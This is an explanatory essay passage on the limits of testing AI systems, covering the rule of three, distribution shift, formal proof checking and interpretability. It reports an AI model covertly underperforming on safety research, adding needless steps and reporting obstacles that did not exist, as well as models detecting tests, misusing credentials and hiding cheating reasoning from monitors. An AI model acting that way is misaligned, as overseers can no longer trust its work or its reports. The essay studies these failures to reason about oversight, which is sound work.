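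The same reasoning works for any system. If each use fails with probability p, and the uses are independent, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three and describe the result as an upper bound with 95% confidence. If the true rate were above the bound, a record with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

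| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Daily failures at that rate, with 100 million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but the tests can't show that. One failure in the n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

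Marking three million tests by hand, at ten minutes each, would take one person about 250 working years. A program could do it much faster, but its mistakes then have to be accounted for. If it detects only half of all failures, n tests with no detected failures bound the true failure rate at 6/n rather than 3/n, and people seldom know exactly what fraction it detects.

Whether a hundred failures a day are acceptable depends on what they are. A hundred clumsy sentences hardly matter, and even a hundred wrong doses might be an improvement if the doctors and pharmacists whom the system replaced would have given a thousand. People rarely meet a standard of one failure in a million either, so it is fair to compare the system with whatever would happen without it. But people's mistakes are scattered, while copies of one model share their faults, so the hundred failures might all fall on patients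 with the same unusual condition, on the same day, in every hospital that uses the model.

Testing alone can't show that the worst accidents are rare enough. Aviation authorities expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by the rule of three would take three billion hours of faultless testing, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Aircraft makers instead rely on knowing how the parts work and on duplicating the critical ones, so that an accident requires several unrelated failures at once. Anyone putting an opaque system in charge of something equally dangerous would have neither a long enough test record nor the engineering knowledge.

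### When use differs from the tests

The rule of three also assumes that future uses resemble the tests, and they often don't. Suppose a system fails on 0.1% of ordinary requests and 5% of strange ones. If 1% of the test questions are strange, its measured failure rate is about 0.15%. If 10% of customers' requests are strange, the rate in use is 0.59%, almost four times higher, although the system hasn't changed.

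Hatherley describes how this happens in medicine. A hospital installs new record-keeping software that formats the data differently, or wealthier people move into the district and bring different illnesses. A celebrity announces a rare diagnosis, and many worried people ask their doctors about it. Users may also look for failures on purpose. Somebody who tries a thousand ways to get a model to explain how to make a weapon needs only one to work, and the model's average failure rate is a poor guide to how long that will take.

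The usual remedy is to update the model with new data, but this creates its own problems. In one of Hatherley's examples, a doctor enters a patient's symptoms and gets one diagnosis, then sees an identical patient after an update and gets another. The newer diagnosis may be worse, since extra training data can make a model less accurate overall or for particular groups. Doctors also learn from experience when to rely on a system, and updates make that knowledge out of date. Hatherley cites a finding that updates sharply reduced the accuracy of people working with a model until they learned how the new version behaved.

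Strictly, a test record applies to only one version of a model and has to be started again after each update. Successive versions have a lot in common, so in practice some of the evidence carries over, but nobody has a good way to calculate how much. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that evidence that established confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next.

A system may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognized the conditions of an emissions test and turned up the pollution controls until the test ended. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this deliberately, but a language model can learn to do something similar without anyone intending it, because its training data includes a lot of text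 about how people test language models.

Models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave better. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is meant to measure, and its researchers were somewhat surprised to find that these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to behave better in use, so the test was good for ranking models but poor at predicting how often each would misbehave. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the problem is growing, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra had.

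OpenAI tries to avoid this by having a new model continue real conversations from the middle. It also has other AI agents search for ways to make a model misbehave. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. This kind of search can find failures that random testing might never find, but it can't measure how often models fail, because the agents deliberately choose cases that are likely to go wrong.

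### Worse work that looked like honest effort

All these calculations depend on somebody being able to recognize a failure. In November 2026 OpenAI reported a case in which recognizing failure was the main difficulty. Its researchers had noticed in August that GPT-6 Astra was unusually bad at some research on AI safety. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, gave up on solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had created itself. One project, meant to measure sabotage by AI models, made no progress for days until the researchers switched to another model.

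OpenAI built pairs of programming tasks to test whether the subject of the work was the cause. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, both tasks in a pair used technically identical code. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, making one version look like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

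Both scores are low, so someone who saw only the safety version would probably have concluded that the tasks were hard. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that Astra's written reasoning seldom contained an obvious decision to do less, and that OpenAI's monitoring programs mostly failed to flag the behaviour. Comparing the two versions revealed it, but someone first had to suspect that the framing mattered. If the graded items were independent, about 500 in each version would be enough to detect a gap this large four times out of five.

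OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research or hide its abilities. Its simplest explanation is that the model was too cautious. Much safety work involves things that sound harmful, such as training a model to evade a monitor, and telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. An open refusal would have been reasonable for some of these tasks. Neel Nanda objected that an aligned model would just tell the user it didn't want to help.

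The gap grew from almost nothing to six percentage points during reinforcement learning. OpenAI also found that, in certain tests, one of the programs that score answers in this training gave a higher score for doing less of the job without saying so than for either refusing or doing all of it. OpenAI could not establish that this caused the gap. Even the possibility is awkward for computational reliabilism, because the training that improves a model's measured performance may also teach it to fail in ways the measurement can't detect.

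The harm is also hard to confine to one subject. A researcher who used Astra to test a safety method might wrongly conclude that the method didn't work, and drop it.

### Checking the output instead of the system

For some tasks, nobody needs to trust the system. If a program gives 83 times 97 as a factorization of 8,051, anyone can confirm it by multiplying the two numbers, even if the program is unreliable or dishonest, or found the answer by luck.

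The most striking example so far is Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, whose 17 million lines of Lean are too many for any person to read. Alpöge said that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). So nobody fully understood the proof or the system that found much of it, but within a day mathematicians knew that the proof was correct.

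They could know this because checking a proof is far simpler than finding one. In a formal proof, every step has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Here is a tiny case. Write S(n) for the number after n, so that 2 is S(S(0)), and define addition by two rules:

A: n + 0 = n
B: n + S(m) = S(n + m)

A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 then goes as follows:

1. 2 + 2 = S(2 + 1), by rule B, because 2 is S(1).
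2. 2 + 1 = S(2 + 0), by rule B, because 1 is S(0).
3. 2 + 0 = 2, by rule A.
4. Therefore 2 + 1 = S(2) = 3, and 2 + 2 = S(3) = 4, by substitution.

A checker only has to compare each line with the rule it cites. This doesn't require understanding what a number is or why anyone would take these steps. If a line were 2 + 1 = 2, no rule would produce it, and the checker would reject the proof. Seventeen million lines take longer to check than four, but the checker handles each line the same way.

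In Lean, a small piece of code called the kernel checks the proof, so people need to trust only the kernel and not the enormous proof. The kernel could contain a mistake, as Lean has had bugs before. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. Doboszewski and Elder recommend that astronomers use independent checks in the same way. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof also come with their own formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

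A valid proof could still prove the wrong thing. An AI system might define "Riemann hypothesis" as some easier statement and prove that. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had ruled this out by publishing a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, more than a year before anyone had a proof (*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 2025). In a joint statement that appears in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities say that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib. The checks used a plain export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not affect them. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland separately confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

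People therefore had to understand only one statement and one small program. A deceptive model could not have passed off a false proof, because the checker would have rejected it. But a checker cannot detect when a model withholds an answer. If a model quietly put less effort into a problem, as Astra did, it would return no proof, and nobody could tell whether it had held back or the problem was too hard.

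### Why most tasks have no such checker

A checker needs a specification, an exact statement of what counts as success. Specifications are hard to write even for simple jobs. Someone who wants a program to sort a list might specify only that each item in the output must be at least as large as the one before. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy this, so the specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

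Some commercial software does have good specifications. Lean's own website describes how Amazon's cloud business verifies Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may open which files. Its engineers modeled Cedar in Lean and proved security properties of the model, such as that a rule forbidding access always overrides one allowing it. Customers use a separate program, so the engineers also run the program and the model on many inputs and compare the results. The proof is certain, but the evidence that the program matches the model comes from testing. Neither the proof nor the testing can detect that a company has written a rule that lets the wrong person in.

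Most of the work people want from a general system is further from mathematics than this. A program can check the arithmetic in a tax return, but whether a dinner was a business expense depends on what happened at the dinner. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a treatment plan wise or a job reference fair. Experts can often judge such things, but they disagree and get tired, and reviewing a long plan properly may take as long as writing one.

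A partial specification can still prevent the worst outcomes. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Durán lists its failings as poor testing, cryptic error messages and the lack of any backup safety mechanism. An earlier model had some of the same software faults, but its hardware physically blocked overdoses, so the faults did no comparable harm. Engineers can build a limit like that without specifying the ideal treatment. An opaque system that recommends doses or makes payments could work inside similar limits, and people would have to trust it only with the choices the limits leave open.

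### What a partial look inside adds

When nobody can check a system's output and the tests can't be large enough, even an incomplete view of its workings can reveal faults that tests miss because the test data share them. In the 1990s a group of American researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. A neural network was among their most accurate methods. But a simpler method, trained on the same records, produced a readable rule that patients with asthma were at lower risk of dying. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care had saved many of them. The network had presumably learned the same pattern. Rich Caruana, who had trained it, advised against using it on patients.

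More tests on the same kind of records would have made the network look even better, because the pattern was real in those records. A randomized trial could have exposed the fault, but only by sending some people with asthma home. Reading one rule exposed it without putting any patients at risk.

Understanding how a system works can also show how far a test result applies beyond the cases tested. The small network that adds on a 113-hour clock is an ideal example, because people who know its method know why it works. Researchers understand only parts of how large models work, but they have already used that knowledge to cast doubt on whether models that seemed to have unlearned dangerous knowledge really had.

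Astra's written reasoning suggests how useful such fragments can be. When OpenAI left out open refusals, the gap between the safety and capabilities versions fell only from 6 percentage points to 5. Leaving out the cases in which Astra wrote that it would withhold help brought it to 4.7. OpenAI then removed every case with even a brief ethical doubt in the reasoning, and the gap fell to 0.75 points. The doubts don't prove what caused the poor work, and some may simply mark the tasks that sounded worst, but they gave the researchers a much better idea of where to look for the cause than the outputs had.

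Combining such a signal with tests helps, but only up to a point. Suppose that testing leaves a 2% chance that a model is secretly holding back on some task, and that a detector reading the model's internal activity catches 90% of models that do this and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. If the detector finds nothing, that one measurement lowers the chance about tenfold, to 0.2%, which is still two thousand times higher than one in a million. This calculation also assumes that the detector doesn't miss the same cases that the tests miss.

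The 90% detection rate also has to be measured by testing the detector on models known to hold back, and these may not resemble the models that matter. Training can make a detector less reliable. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that when they penalized a model for writing that it planned to cheat, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. A company that wants a detector to remain good evidence therefore has to avoid using it to train the model, even though training away whatever it flags would be the quickest way to make the model look safe.
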